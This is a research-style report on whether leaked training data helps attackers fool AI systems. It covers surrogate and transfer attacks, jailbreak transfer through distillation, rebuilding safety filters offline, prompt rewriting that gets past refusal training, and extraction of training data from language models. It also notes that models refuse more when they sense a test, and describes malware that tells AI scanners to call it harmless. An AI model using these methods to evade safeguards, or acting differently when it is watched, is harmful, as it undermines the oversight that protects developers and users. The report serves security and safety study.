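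An attacker can replace much of the data with queries to the victim model. Li and colleagues recount that Papernot and colleagues trained early surrogates this way, without a large training set of their own. The attacker labels a few inputs by querying the victim and trains a rough surrogate on them. The attacker then creates new inputs that should reveal where the surrogate is wrong, labels them the same way, and trains again.

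Each answer reveals a little of what the victim learned from its training data, so an attacker who can query the victim indirectly gains information about the whole training set, as Richards and colleagues point out. After thousands of queries, the surrogate may be closer to the victim than one trained on the original training data, because it copies the victim's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

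Exact data should therefore add little against a service that anyone can query cheaply. But someone trying to hide a truck from an aircraft can't query the aircraft's detection model, so they have to rely on data alone.

### Any error or one chosen error

Causing a particular error is usually harder than causing any error, because the surrogate and the victim both have to be wrong in the same way. A truck driver may not care whether the detector reports a bus, a shed or nothing at all, but someone who wants it to report an ambulance needs that exact label. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) summarises the view at the time: attacks that only need to cause some error transfer easily, but attacks that aim at a particular label rarely transfer with that label.

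In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues measured how much partial knowledge hinders an attacker who needs to cause a specific error. They used the 2015 attack by Papernot and colleagues to make a network misread handwritten digits as other digits the attacker chose. In each experiment, they limited one kind of knowledge and compared the attack's success rate on the attacker's own surrogate model with its success rate on the victim model.

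| What the attacker has | Success on the surrogate | Success on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| The victim model itself | 80% | 80% |
| 70% of the training images | 93% | 18% |
| 80% of the training images, plus others like them | 90–96% | 18–19% |
| A surrogate with fewer neurons | 82% | 20% |
| A surrogate with one layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Only the middle of each image | 67–86% | 3–7% |

The first three rows don't show how much of the drop in success from 80% to 18% comes from losing 20–30% of the training data, because the attacker in the first row also had the victim model.

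The two rows on surrogate design are more useful for judging the intruder's chances. Suciu and colleagues limited only the attacker's knowledge of the architecture there, so the attacker apparently had all the training images. Success was still only 10–20%, about the same as for attackers with the right architecture and 70–80% of the images. For this attack, exact data was of little use without the right architecture. (This attack looks for the smallest change that works, so a more forceful one might have done better.)

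More recent attacks cause chosen errors much more often. The attack by Nie and colleagues usually caused them in commercial models, using only public surrogates. Exact data may therefore matter less for causing chosen errors than it did in 2018, at least for systems that recognise everyday objects.

### One attempt or many

Suppose a similar set gives an adversary a 30% chance of success per attempt, and the exact data would raise this to 60%. With a single attempt, the stolen data doubles the adversary's chances. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

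$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\% \qquad \text{against} \qquad 1 - 0.4^{10} \approx 99.99\%$$

and the theft has gained the adversary less than 3 percentage points. A spammer is close to the second case and a truck driver to the first. (Real attempts are rarely independent. If the surrogate is wrong about what the detector looks for, all ten may fail together.)

An adversary with one attempt also needs to know beforehand how likely the attack is to succeed. Suciu and colleagues' attackers would have badly overestimated their chances. An attacker with 70% of the training images had a 93% success rate on the surrogate but would have had 18% on the victim. Testing the attack offline on a second model would have given a more accurate estimate.

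Exact data can make such tests more reliable. An intruder with the detector's photographs can train ten mock detectors of different designs on them and try a camouflage pattern on each. If the pattern fools nine of the ten, the driver has good reason to go ahead. If it fools only those of one design, the driver knows that success depends on whether the air force chose that design. Someone with a similar set can run the same test, but also has to guess how much the real photographs differ from theirs.

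This gain in predictability could matter more to a cautious adversary than a higher average success rate. Suppose an adversary will act only if the chance of success is at least 40%, and is choosing between two attacks that each work 50% of the time on average. The adversary could accept the one whose success rate is between 45% and 55%, but might reject the one whose rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

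However, the adversary may not need the photographs for this benefit. In the experiments by Richards and colleagues, the uncertainty came mainly from not knowing the victim's categories, and the masked attack removed most of that uncertainty without using any of the victim's data. A leaked manual listing the categories could help in the same way.

### Where the exact data matters most

All of these attacks on image classifiers used the kind of photographs that anyone can find online, so the exact data has little value for them. It should matter more in specialised fields, where outsiders may have no similar set. If the vehicle detector uses ordinary colour photographs, an adversary can rent an aircraft and take reasonably similar ones. But the stolen files may be the adversary's only examples if the detector uses an infrared sensor that only the air force owns.

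In specialised fields, the files may also reveal how the system represents and labels its inputs. Richards and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model to judge pain from patients' faces. Someone hoping to obtain drugs could collect photographs of faces in pain, but medicine has many ways of classifying pain, and they wouldn't know which one the hospital used. Antivirus companies also disagree about how to divide malware into families, and some keep secret which features of a program they examine. In Suciu and colleagues' digit experiment, attackers who could see only part of each input did worst.

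Exact data should therefore help most when an adversary can't query the system, has no good substitute for its data, can make only small changes, and has just one or two attempts. It probably helps more if the adversary also needs the system to make one particular error. An attack on a military detector could meet all of these conditions, while an attack on a public image-recognition service meets few of them.

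Several groups using different methods have found that substitutes work well on everyday images, including on commercial services, so the evidence for this is fairly strong. There is much weaker evidence that exact data matters in specialised fields, and it rests mostly on reasoning and on experiments with public images. None of these studies compared a specialised system's real training data with the best substitute an outsider could collect, or tested the resulting attacks on physical objects.

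## Does this apply to language models and their safety filters?

A chatbot runs on a language model, which first learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing. Its developers then train it on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal so that the model learns to decline similar requests. Many companies also add a safety filter, a separate model that reads each prompt, and often each answer, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak is an evasion attack in which a prompt gets a harmful answer despite these safeguards.

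Three collections of text correspond to the vehicle detector's photographs:

| Exposed data | Contents | What an adversary could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples | Harmful requests with the refusals the developers want | Which topics, languages and phrasings the safety training covered |
| Filter training data | Prompts labelled safe or harmful | Where the developers drew the line, and how to train a surrogate filter |
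| Safety test prompts | Harmful requests that the model should refuse, often with harmless ones that it should answer | What the developers checked before release |

In principle, an adversary can use these texts in the same ways as the photographs. But much safety data is already public, and anyone with an account can query most commercial models.

### Where the refusal examples stop

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two reasons why safety training fails. The first is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. The second, "mismatched generalization", is that general training covers far more than safety training, so a model may be able to understand and answer a request in a form that none of the refusal examples resembled.

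This coverage gap is more dangerous than the missing snow. A vehicle detector trained without images of snow may work badly in snow, but a language model given a request unlike its refusal examples may fail to refuse and still do the harmful task well.

Someone with the refusal examples could look for such gaps by counting. If 98% of the examples are in English and the model also works in Swahili, they could try Swahili. This might not work, because the model may have learned to refuse in every language from the English examples alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested whether a model that resists several attack techniques individually can fail when someone combines them. It reports that its experiments support the explanation by Wei and colleagues.

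Refusal training can also teach a model shortcuts. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests for testing models. Many of the requests used openly criminal or alarming language that a real attacker would probably avoid. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were nearly identical to another request in the set.

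Golchin and Wetter then had a language model rewrite the requests to remove the alarming language but keep their substance. They gave both versions to ten models and measured how often each model gave a harmful answer. They did the same with a third public set, StrongREJECT, which they had not used to design the rewriting.

| Test set | Harmful answers to the original requests | Harmful answers to the rewritten requests |
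|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% |

On AdvBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 82.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.5% to 87.0% for GLM 5.1. Newer models have replaced all ten and may do better.

The alarming words may not explain the whole difference, because the rewriting also moved many requests into invented settings and the experiment doesn't separate the two changes. GPT-5.1 both wrote the new versions and judged the answers, although the researchers compared its judgements with those of people. Both researchers work for Labelbox, a company that supplies training data, so they have a commercial interest in showing that existing datasets are poor.

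Still, the result gives some indication of how useful stolen refusal data would be. Golchin and Wetter used only public prompts, yet their method succeeded against models from about eight developers without access to their private refusal examples. They infer that the private data probably relies on similar wording. If so, the public data was a good substitute. Since 87.5% of the AdvBench rewrites worked at the first attempt, the exact refusal examples could have raised that rate by at most 12.5 percentage points.

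### Surrogates trained on another model's answers

Most adversaries can't afford to train a large language model from scratch. They can get a surrogate more cheaply through distillation, which means training an existing model on the target's answers so that it behaves more like the target. Developers also distill models for ordinary reasons, such as improving a small model, so one model's answers often end up in another's training data.

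Angell, Brinkmann and He (*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, 2025) tested whether this makes jailbreaks transfer better. They began with 20 openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and a public collection of 10,329 jailbreaks (33 techniques applied to 313 harmful requests). Each model answered every jailbreak ten times, and another language model scored each answer from 0 (safe or useless) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores and counted it as successful if the highest score was above 0.5.

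They also measured how similar the models were to each other, using 10,000 harmless instructions. A language model turns each instruction into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. For every instruction, Angell and colleagues found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, its "neighbours". If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of all such neighbour pairs in two models, their similarity is

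$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

which is the number of pairs that both models have, divided by the number that at least one of them has. The value is 1 if the models agree on every neighbour and 0 if they agree on none.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted whether it would succeed on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also gave good predictions, but no very similar pair gave bad ones. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. A similar surrogate would therefore be especially useful to a cautious adversary, who could use it to choose which jailbreaks to try.

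Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more similar. For each of three target models, they trained a student model from a different family on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests, to keep it from losing its safety training. They sent the targets no harmful requests for this training.

Training a Qwen model on a Gemma model's answers produced the largest gain in similarity, from 0.28 to 0.42, or roughly from 44 shared neighbours out of 100 to 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student after this training worked better on the target than those that were strong on the student beforehand. This held for both the public collection and new jailbreaks that the researchers computed on the students.

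The researchers tested only three pairs of models and one way of computing new jailbreaks. They also compared each student with itself before training, which doesn't separate the effect of copying this particular target from the effect of extra training in general. Distillation between models in the same family hardly changed how similar they were, so an adversary who already has a close relative of the target may gain little from distilling it.

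The students learned from harmless questions and answers, which included no refusals by the target. A developer who keeps the refusal examples secret but lets ordinary training conversations leak could therefore still help an adversary build a better surrogate, although an adversary who can pay for 52,000 answers doesn't need the leak.

Distillation also doesn't copy everything. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained student models on text from models with a planted trigger that made them refuse almost every time. The students inherited little of this behaviour from the text, but considerably more when they learned from the original model's probabilities for each possible next token, which commercial services don't usually reveal in full. Broader traits, such as behaviour associated with a benchmark, carried over even through sequences of numbers that appeared unrelated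 to it. A surrogate trained only on a target's text may therefore share its general weaknesses but miss some specific ones.

### Rebuilding a filter offline

Angell and colleagues recommend separate filters, partly because attackers can use distillation against safeguards trained into the model. But a filter is a classifier, like the vehicle detector, so an adversary who has its labelled examples can attack it through a surrogate too.

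Some safety filters are trained on public data, so an attacker wouldn't need to steal it. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents three versions of a filter called LR-Guard, each trained on a different public dataset. All three are built on Llama-3.1-8B, which is openly available. Anyone could download the same data and base model, train a close copy of the filter, and practise attacks on it.

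Even without training a copy, an adversary could look for shortcuts in the data, as with the spam filters. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) examined 26 public safety datasets. For 14 of them, it could score a simple classifier that sees which words a text contains but not their order, and it found that those words predict the label. A filter trained on such data may have learned to detect the words rather than the harm, though a large model could have learned something better.

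The surrogate has to resemble the filter in more than its data. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) altered harmless images so that filters for images and text would block them. The attacks succeeded 75.6–85.9% of the time on the filter they were computed for, but only 0.7–3.7% of the time on other filters. The paper attributes this gap to the filters' different vision encoders. None of these filters was a surrogate trained to copy another, so an adversary with the right data may succeed more often.

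*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) found a similar divide for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes for someone else, such as a web page. An attack computed on one defended Llama model succeeded 63.9% of the time on another Llama model with a newer version of the same defence, but attacks computed on Mistral and Qwen models never succeeded on it. Knowing which base model the developers started from may help an attacker more than having a copy of their training examples.

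Attackers can use queries in place of exposed data against language models' safety filters too. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports using only responses from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 to build surrogate filters that closely reproduce how those systems moderate content.

### The missing comparison

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared attackers who have a system's safety data with otherwise identical attackers who don't. Researchers usually give the attacker a model instead of the data. In *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transferred jailbreaks, the attacker has full access to a public model and prepares the attack without querying the target. *AnchorRep* doesn't specify whether the attacker also has the target's refusal examples.

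*CounterSteer* (2026) comes closest to making the missing comparison. It describes a defence against prompt injection that shifts a model's internal numbers in a fixed direction, which the developers calculate from sample texts. In one test, the attacker followed the published method to build a surrogate of the defended model, but the paper states that this doesn't test whether the specific samples matter.

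A proper test would be fairly easy to run on a filter with public training data. Researchers could train one group of surrogates on the filter's own examples and another on an equally large set from elsewhere, with the same base model in both groups. They would compute attacks on each group without querying the real filter, then count how many get past it. Repeating the test with queries allowed would show how quickly the advantage of having the data disappears.

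It probably disappears quickly for a public chatbot, as for any service that is cheap to query. Stolen data should matter more for a filter that outsiders can't reach. Suppose a government agency trains a filter to stop documents about a secret programme from leaving its network. Someone outside can't test documents on it, and the labelled examples might be the only clue to what it would miss. (They would probably also contain some of the secrets, which would be a more urgent problem.)

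### What people gain from public safety data

Developers who use public datasets don't have to pay people to write and label thousands of harmful prompts, and they can compare their filters with other developers'. *Poly-Guard* (2025) released a public dataset and compared 19 filters on it, including closed products from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Customers of those companies could hardly make that comparison from each company's private tests.

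A common dataset can also reveal gaps that affect the whole field. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that existing safety datasets each cover only some of the risks and categorise them inconsistently. They published 32,460 human-labelled examples in 15 categories of harm. Filters meant to handle all the categories at once did worse because different threats required different dividing lines, so the team built a system that uses specialised filters instead.

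Outsiders can also check public data for mistakes. Golchin and Wetter needed the AdvBench prompts to find the repetition in them. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared the sources of a safety training set with three public tests of refusal. The training sources overlapped with 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts (185 of them exactly), but with only 2 of 520 in AdvBench and 3 of 200 in XSTest. The researchers removed the overlapping BeaverTails prompts before reporting their results, which they could do only because they had access to both the training sources and the test.

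### Published prompts and new ones

If models learn to refuse the published test prompts in particular, an adversary who writes new prompts will succeed more often than their test scores suggest. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open safety filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Every filter with a reported comparison did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%.

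These figures need a correction because about 500 of the 1,300 published prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so it scores much better on the published set even if it is equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both. The last two columns below give the share of harmful prompts that each filter caught, estimated from Young's totals. The estimates are ranges because he doesn't report the filters' results on the 10 new harmless prompts separately.

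| Filter | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, published | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

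With this correction, LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop of 26 points all but vanishes. The three best filters still do far worse on the new prompts.

That could mean their developers trained them on the published prompts or very similar ones. But the new prompts were also subtler, and many presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Young wrote them himself and may have favoured styles he expected to work. He acknowledges that he can't prove contamination. The published prompts also varied greatly in difficulty, so publication alone doesn't make a prompt easy to catch. Averaged over all ten filters, the error rate was 9–28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard test set, but 57% on jailbreaks collected from the internet, which were also public.

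*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop for the public filter protectai-v2. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on prompts from JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation. However, protectai-v2 may have failed because its developers built it to detect prompt injection, while JailbreakBench consists mostly of plain requests.

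The evidence of memorisation is stronger outside safety testing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined base models, which haven't had the later training that makes them chatbots. Across 20 benchmarks, some of these models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in their input. Some models' scores dropped substantially when leaked items earned no credit. Safety prompts are also online, so models have probably been trained on many of them, but training on a harmful request doesn't by itself teach a model to refuse it.

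A model might also refuse published prompts more often because they look like tests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) inserted a cue signalling a safety evaluation into prompts. Refusal rates rose by an average of 13.8 percentage points for harmful prompts and 3.9 for harmless ones across four models and six languages. But a prompt that only resembles a famous test is a much weaker signal than a deliberately added cue. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that 24 of 37 open models could tell tests from ordinary use better than chance, though even the best did so only moderately well. When they changed how HarmBench requests were framed, only 21 of 140 comparisons showed a statistically significant effect on the models' behaviour.

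None of these studies compared published prompts with new ones of the same kind. That would require people to write new prompts following the original instructions, match them to the published ones for topic, wording and difficulty, and give both sets to the same models. Until someone does this, a low score on new prompts could mean that the model has memorised the old ones or that the new ones are harder.

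## How do adversaries get the data, and have they used it?

An adversary can get the data behind an AI system without breaking into the developer's server. The data may already be public, a supplier may have lost it, or the model may repeat parts of it in response to certain prompts. There is good evidence that data gets out by all three routes, but much less that anyone has then used it to fool a working system. The clearest case is an exercise in which Microsoft attacked one of its own services.

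### Public datasets and published details

Most organisations find it hard and expensive to collect and label enough data, so they rely on public or commercial datasets (Smith and Ingram, 2025, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*). The vehicle detector's developers might have started with a public collection of aerial photographs and added a few thousand of their own. Anyone who worked out which collection they used could then legally download most of the training data.

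*ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, includes this technique. MITRE says a dataset may help an adversary even if it only resembles the victim's. It rates the technique "demonstrated" and reserves "realized" for techniques that real attackers have used. Some datasets require registration, and a victim that hosts the data itself may be able to see who downloaded it. This helps little with a popular dataset, because nearly everyone who downloaded it will have had an innocent reason.

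Research papers and company blogs can reveal the rest of the design. According to MITRE, organisations often train a publicly known network design on private data, so an adversary who learns the design can build a more realistic surrogate. Knowing the design could help the adversary more than having the data, judging by the experiments by Alecci and colleagues, where attacks did badly when the surrogate had the wrong architecture.

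Published details can be enough to rebuild a model. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it worried about misuse. Researchers at Brown University replicated the model before OpenAI released it, using the details OpenAI had published along with openly available tools and data.

### Theft and open storage

Adversaries can exploit some exposures without any skill. Clearview AI sells a facial recognition tool that police forces use. In 2020, researchers from the company spiderSilk found that Clearview had protected its source code with a password but let anyone register for an account. The code repository contained keys to cloud storage that held 70,000 video samples.

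MITRE treats these videos as training data and warns that access to such data lets an attacker cause "an arbitrary misclassification in the deployed model". This claim is far stronger than the evidence supports. In experiments by Suciu and colleagues, attackers who had most or all of a model's training images, but not the model, usually failed to cause the error they wanted.

While publishing training data, Microsoft researchers shared a link that was supposed to open certain files but opened the entire storage account, the security site BeyondMachines reports. The account held 38 terabytes of private data, including passwords, backups of two employees' computers and over 30,000 internal messages. The link also gave visitors full control of the account, so they could have changed files as well as read them. Anyone who finds a leak like this therefore also has to consider whether someone poisoned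 the data.

Attackers can also reach developers through the free software that developers install. For five days in December 2022, people who installed a test version of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, could receive a malicious package with the same name as one of PyTorch's real components. Smith and Ingram report that the package collected usernames, system settings and files from the user's home directory, and sent them to the attacker. A developer's home directory may well contain training data, or passwords for the systems that store it.

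### The Mercor breach

A similar attack in March 2026 reached Mercor, which pays doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company had confirmed a breach. The breach was linked to LiteLLM, a free library that connects other programs to AI services.

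The hacking group TeamPCP planted code in LiteLLM to collect login details. The code was gone within hours of its discovery, but LiteLLM is typically downloaded millions of times a day. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) lists Mercor as the first victim to confirm publicly that it was affected.

It is much less clear what the hackers took. Lapsus$, a gang known for extortion, claimed to have up to 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's questions about the claim. There were also unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

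The Next Web (2026) gave a breakdown based on court filings and the hackers' own claims: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. These add up to slightly more than 4 terabytes, so if the figures are right, training data can't have been a large share of the total. The data could still have included many training examples, because a million examples of 1,000 words each would take up about 6 gigabytes, which is less than the rounding error in "roughly 3 terabytes".

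Meta paused its work with Mercor within days, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), citing WIRED. Meta was reportedly concerned that the breach had revealed how AI companies develop their models. In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter expected rival developers, especially in China, to try to get the data and train on it. The hackers were allegedly asking $1 million for a copy, while Mercor was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day. Kannegieter acknowledged that no outsider knew how much labelled data had leaked.

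The worry was therefore that competitors would copy the models, rather than that anyone would fool them. The same files could also help an adversary fool the models, because a list of expert tasks shows which fields the developers paid to cover, and so which they may have neglected. However, Mercor's customers run public services, so an adversary could look for neglected fields without the files, by asking the models questions. The breach shows that a supplier's software can put a customer's data at risk even if the customer's own servers are secure.

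### Getting training data out of a language model

Language models memorise some of what they read. An adversary can sometimes recover it by extraction, which means querying or inspecting a model until it reveals training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tested how much comes out of nine models whose training data is public:

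1. They downloaded 100 megabytes of Wikipedia and cut out random snippets, each five tokens long.
2. They gave each snippet to the model as a prompt and saved whatever it wrote next.
3. They searched the model's output for passages of at least 50 tokens that also appeared word for word in its training data.

An attacker needs only the first two steps. The third requires the training data, and the researchers used this step to measure how well the attack had worked. They set the minimum match at 50 tokens because shorter matches might be coincidences. Apart from quotations, they found no passage longer than 25 tokens in both the training data and news articles written later, and they doubled that length to be safe.

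Each model generated a billion tokens, of which between 0.16% and 1.44% were memorised, depending on the model. Larger models generally repeated more. Each model's output contained between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised 50-token passages. An earlier attack on GPT-2 had confirmed only about 600 memorised sequences, mainly because people had to check the output by hand with Google searches. Models had probably been revealing much more training data than anyone had been able to verify.

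The researchers also wanted to know how much a model would reveal if they never stopped. Ecologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They can catch and mark $N$ fish, put them back, catch $K$ more, and see how many of those, $L$, have marks. The estimated total is

$$\frac{N K}{L}$$

If researchers mark 100 fish and then catch another 100, of which 20 have marks, they estimate that there are 500 fish in total. This assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. But some memorised passages come up far more often than others, so the method produces too many repeats and underestimates the total.

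Nasr and colleagues used a better method, but its estimates were also too low when they had little data. They estimated from a billion tokens that the largest GPT-Neo model would reveal at least 3.6 million different passages. When they generated 500 times as much text, they found over 30 million. An adversary who stops early may therefore have seen only a small part of what the model would reveal.

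### The attack on ChatGPT

The same method recovered almost nothing from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The researchers suspected that its chatbot training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. They found a type of prompt that made the model stop behaving like a chatbot and produce text like an ordinary web page. It then output training data 150 times as often as it normally did.

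OpenAI hadn't published the training data, so the researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text. They confirmed over 10,000 training examples for $200, or about 2 cents each, and estimated that more queries would extract over ten times as many. They told OpenAI about the flaw 90 days before publishing. The attack didn't work on any other commercial model they tried, so the result is weak evidence of how easily attackers could extract data from today's models.

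This check can confirm only text that was already on the internet. An adversary would learn that the developers had used a particular web page, but could have read the page anyway. If the model also output private text, searching public text would not have confirmed it.

### Recovering the examples that shape a model's behaviour

Refusal examples and other data from later training are of more interest than web pages to someone who wants to get past a model's safeguards. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found a simple way to recover such data. Their term "alignment data" covers examples that teach safe behaviour, instruction following, and particular skills such as mathematics.

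The method uses the chat template, a set of special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Developers usually introduce these markers only in the later stages of training. The researchers gave the model only the markers that open a user's turn. Because the prompt contained no question, the model generated one along with an answer, and the result was often very close to a real training example.

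They tested this on OLMo 2 13B, whose developers have published all its training data, including 939,000 example conversations. One question that the model produced was:

$$12^3 \times 6^4 \div 432 = y$$

The training data contains the same multiple-choice question with the same answer, 5,184, though the four wrong options differ. The working is also nearly identical. In both versions, the exponents appear as ordinary digits, so $6^4$ reads "64". The model is unlikely to have made that mistake independently.

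These two texts had a similarity of 0.70 on a measure that counts differences between characters, below the 0.9 usually needed to count as memorised. The researchers therefore used another model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity between the lists was 0.99. They estimate that matching characters misses at least nine-tenths of the recoverable data.

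That estimate depends on the threshold for similarity in meaning, which Barbero and colleagues set at 0.95 after reading samples. A stricter threshold would give a lower count. A high score also doesn't prove that the model memorised a particular example, because a large dataset may contain many questions of the same type. This matters less to an adversary, who doesn't need to know which texts are exact copies if the whole collection is useful. When the researchers trained another model on the extracted data, it recovered a meaningful amount of the original model's performance.

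This attack doesn't directly apply to commercial chatbots, because the company controls the markers and users can't send them alone. But Barbero and colleagues point out that distillation may expose training data in a similar way by accident. If a model repeats its training examples, anyone who trains on its answers is partly training on the original data. The student models that Angell and colleagues built from other models' answers may have picked up some of those models' training examples.

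### When extraction is worth the trouble

Extraction requires access to a model, and an adversary who can already use the victim model usually has better ways to prepare an attack than recovering its data. Extraction is more useful when two systems share data. For example, a company might release a small open model and train a private safety filter on some of the same examples. An adversary could extract examples from the open model, train a surrogate filter on them and use it to prepare attacks on the private filter.

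Attackers can also extract data from image models. Smith and Ingram cite 2015 research that reconstructed recognisable faces from a facial recognition model. The National Academies committee warned that such attacks can work even with limited access to the model. It added that too much adversarial training could make the attacks easier and show an adversary which attacks the developers had prepared for.

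None of this helps someone who can only watch the aircraft overhead. If the aircraft crashed and they recovered the detector, they could try to extract its training photographs, but they would already have the detector to study.

### What attackers have actually used

MITRE labels each case in its catalogue as an exercise or an incident. Exercises include academic research and companies' tests of their own products. The table shows what mattered most in several cases that involved fooling a system or exposing its data.

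| Case | Type of event | What the attackers used |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure service, 2020 | Exercise by Microsoft staff | The stolen model and its training data |
| Clearview AI, 2020 | Research that exposed a real leak | An open registration page; no attack on the model |
| Palo Alto Networks' detector of malicious web traffic, 2020 | Exercise by company staff | A similar dataset, a published design and queries |
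| Proofpoint's email filter, 2019 | Exercise by an outside security company | A copy of the filter, apparently based on its scores |
| Google Translate and Systran, 2020 | Academic research | A copy built by querying public services |
| Kaspersky's malware detector, 2021 | Exercise by company staff | Knowledge of the features it examined |
| Shanghai tax office's face recognition, from 2018 | Crime | A hijacked camera |
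| ID.me's identity checks, 2020–2021 | Crime | Stolen identities, forged licences and a wig |

The Azure exercise comes closest to the danger that the National Academies committee described. Microsoft's team first gathered information about the target model. They then used a valid account to enter the internal network, where they found and copied the model file and the training data. Afterward, they prepared inputs offline that would make the model fail, and they also attempted evasion online.

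This shows that a team can go from stolen files to an attack on a real service, but not what the data contributed. The team had the model, so they could compute its gradients and didn't need a surrogate. The data probably gave them realistic inputs to start from. They were also Microsoft employees, although a criminal with a stolen password might have got just as far.

The other exercises suggest that attackers don't need the exact data. Palo Alto's researchers trained their own model on data similar to the company's and got similar performance. They then changed malicious samples until a model missed them, though MITRE's wording doesn't make clear whether this was the production model or the copy. Kaspersky's researchers knew only which features their company's detector used, and most of their altered malware files evaded it. The Berkeley researchers copied translation services by querying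 them, and attacks built on the copies also worked on Google's and Systran's websites.

The criminals used simpler methods that involved neither training data nor a copy of the model. The ID.me fraudster photographed himself in wigs for forged driving licences, then wore the same wig for the selfie that the system compared with the licence. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and collected at least $3.4 million before he went to prison. Two people in China used a hijacked camera to fool a facial recognition system and fraudulently collected $77 million.

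Some criminals try to fool AI systems more directly. In 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point found malware containing a hidden instruction for AI scanners to report that it was harmless. It didn't work on the models they tested. Whoever wrote it seems to have guessed how language models respond to instructions, which requires no stolen data.

### The case that these attacks are impractical

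Sceptics can point out that most of the reported successes come from researchers, and that criminals have used simple disguises such as wigs. In a formal finding, the National Academies committee expressed doubts about attacks that need free access to a model, because deployed Air Force systems are protected by ordinary security measures. It also thought that attacks on the surrounding software and networks might be an even larger risk than attacks on the AI itself.

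Smith and Ingram reach a similar conclusion. They cite Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues (2023), who argue that real attackers may not use gradients, the basis of most published attacks. They also cite a 2022 study by the think tank RAND and a 2024 study by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues as evidence that academic attacks often ignore operational conditions and may fail in the real world. They argue that an attacker who has already broken into a network can often attack the AI system more easily by conventional hacking.

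That last argument is persuasive when the data and the working system are in the same place. An intruder who can reach the vehicle detector could slow it down, flood the crew with false alarms or change its output, so they would have little reason to spend months on a camouflage pattern. But training data is often stored elsewhere, such as on a contractor's laptop or with a supplier like Mercor. Someone who breaks in there can't switch off a detector on an aircraft, so studying the data may be their only way to attack it.

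The committee's finding also doesn't rule out an attack by the intruder who has the photographs, because the intruder can use a surrogate in place of the real detector.

The evidence on how criminals behave is a reason to worry less about computed patterns, but it gives little reason to worry less about coverage gaps. If real attackers prefer simple methods, few of them will train ten surrogates and compute a pattern for a tarpaulin. They might still look through the photographs, notice that none show snow, and wait for winter. That takes no mathematics and, as in the ID.me fraud, the attacker looks for something the system handles badly and uses it as it is.

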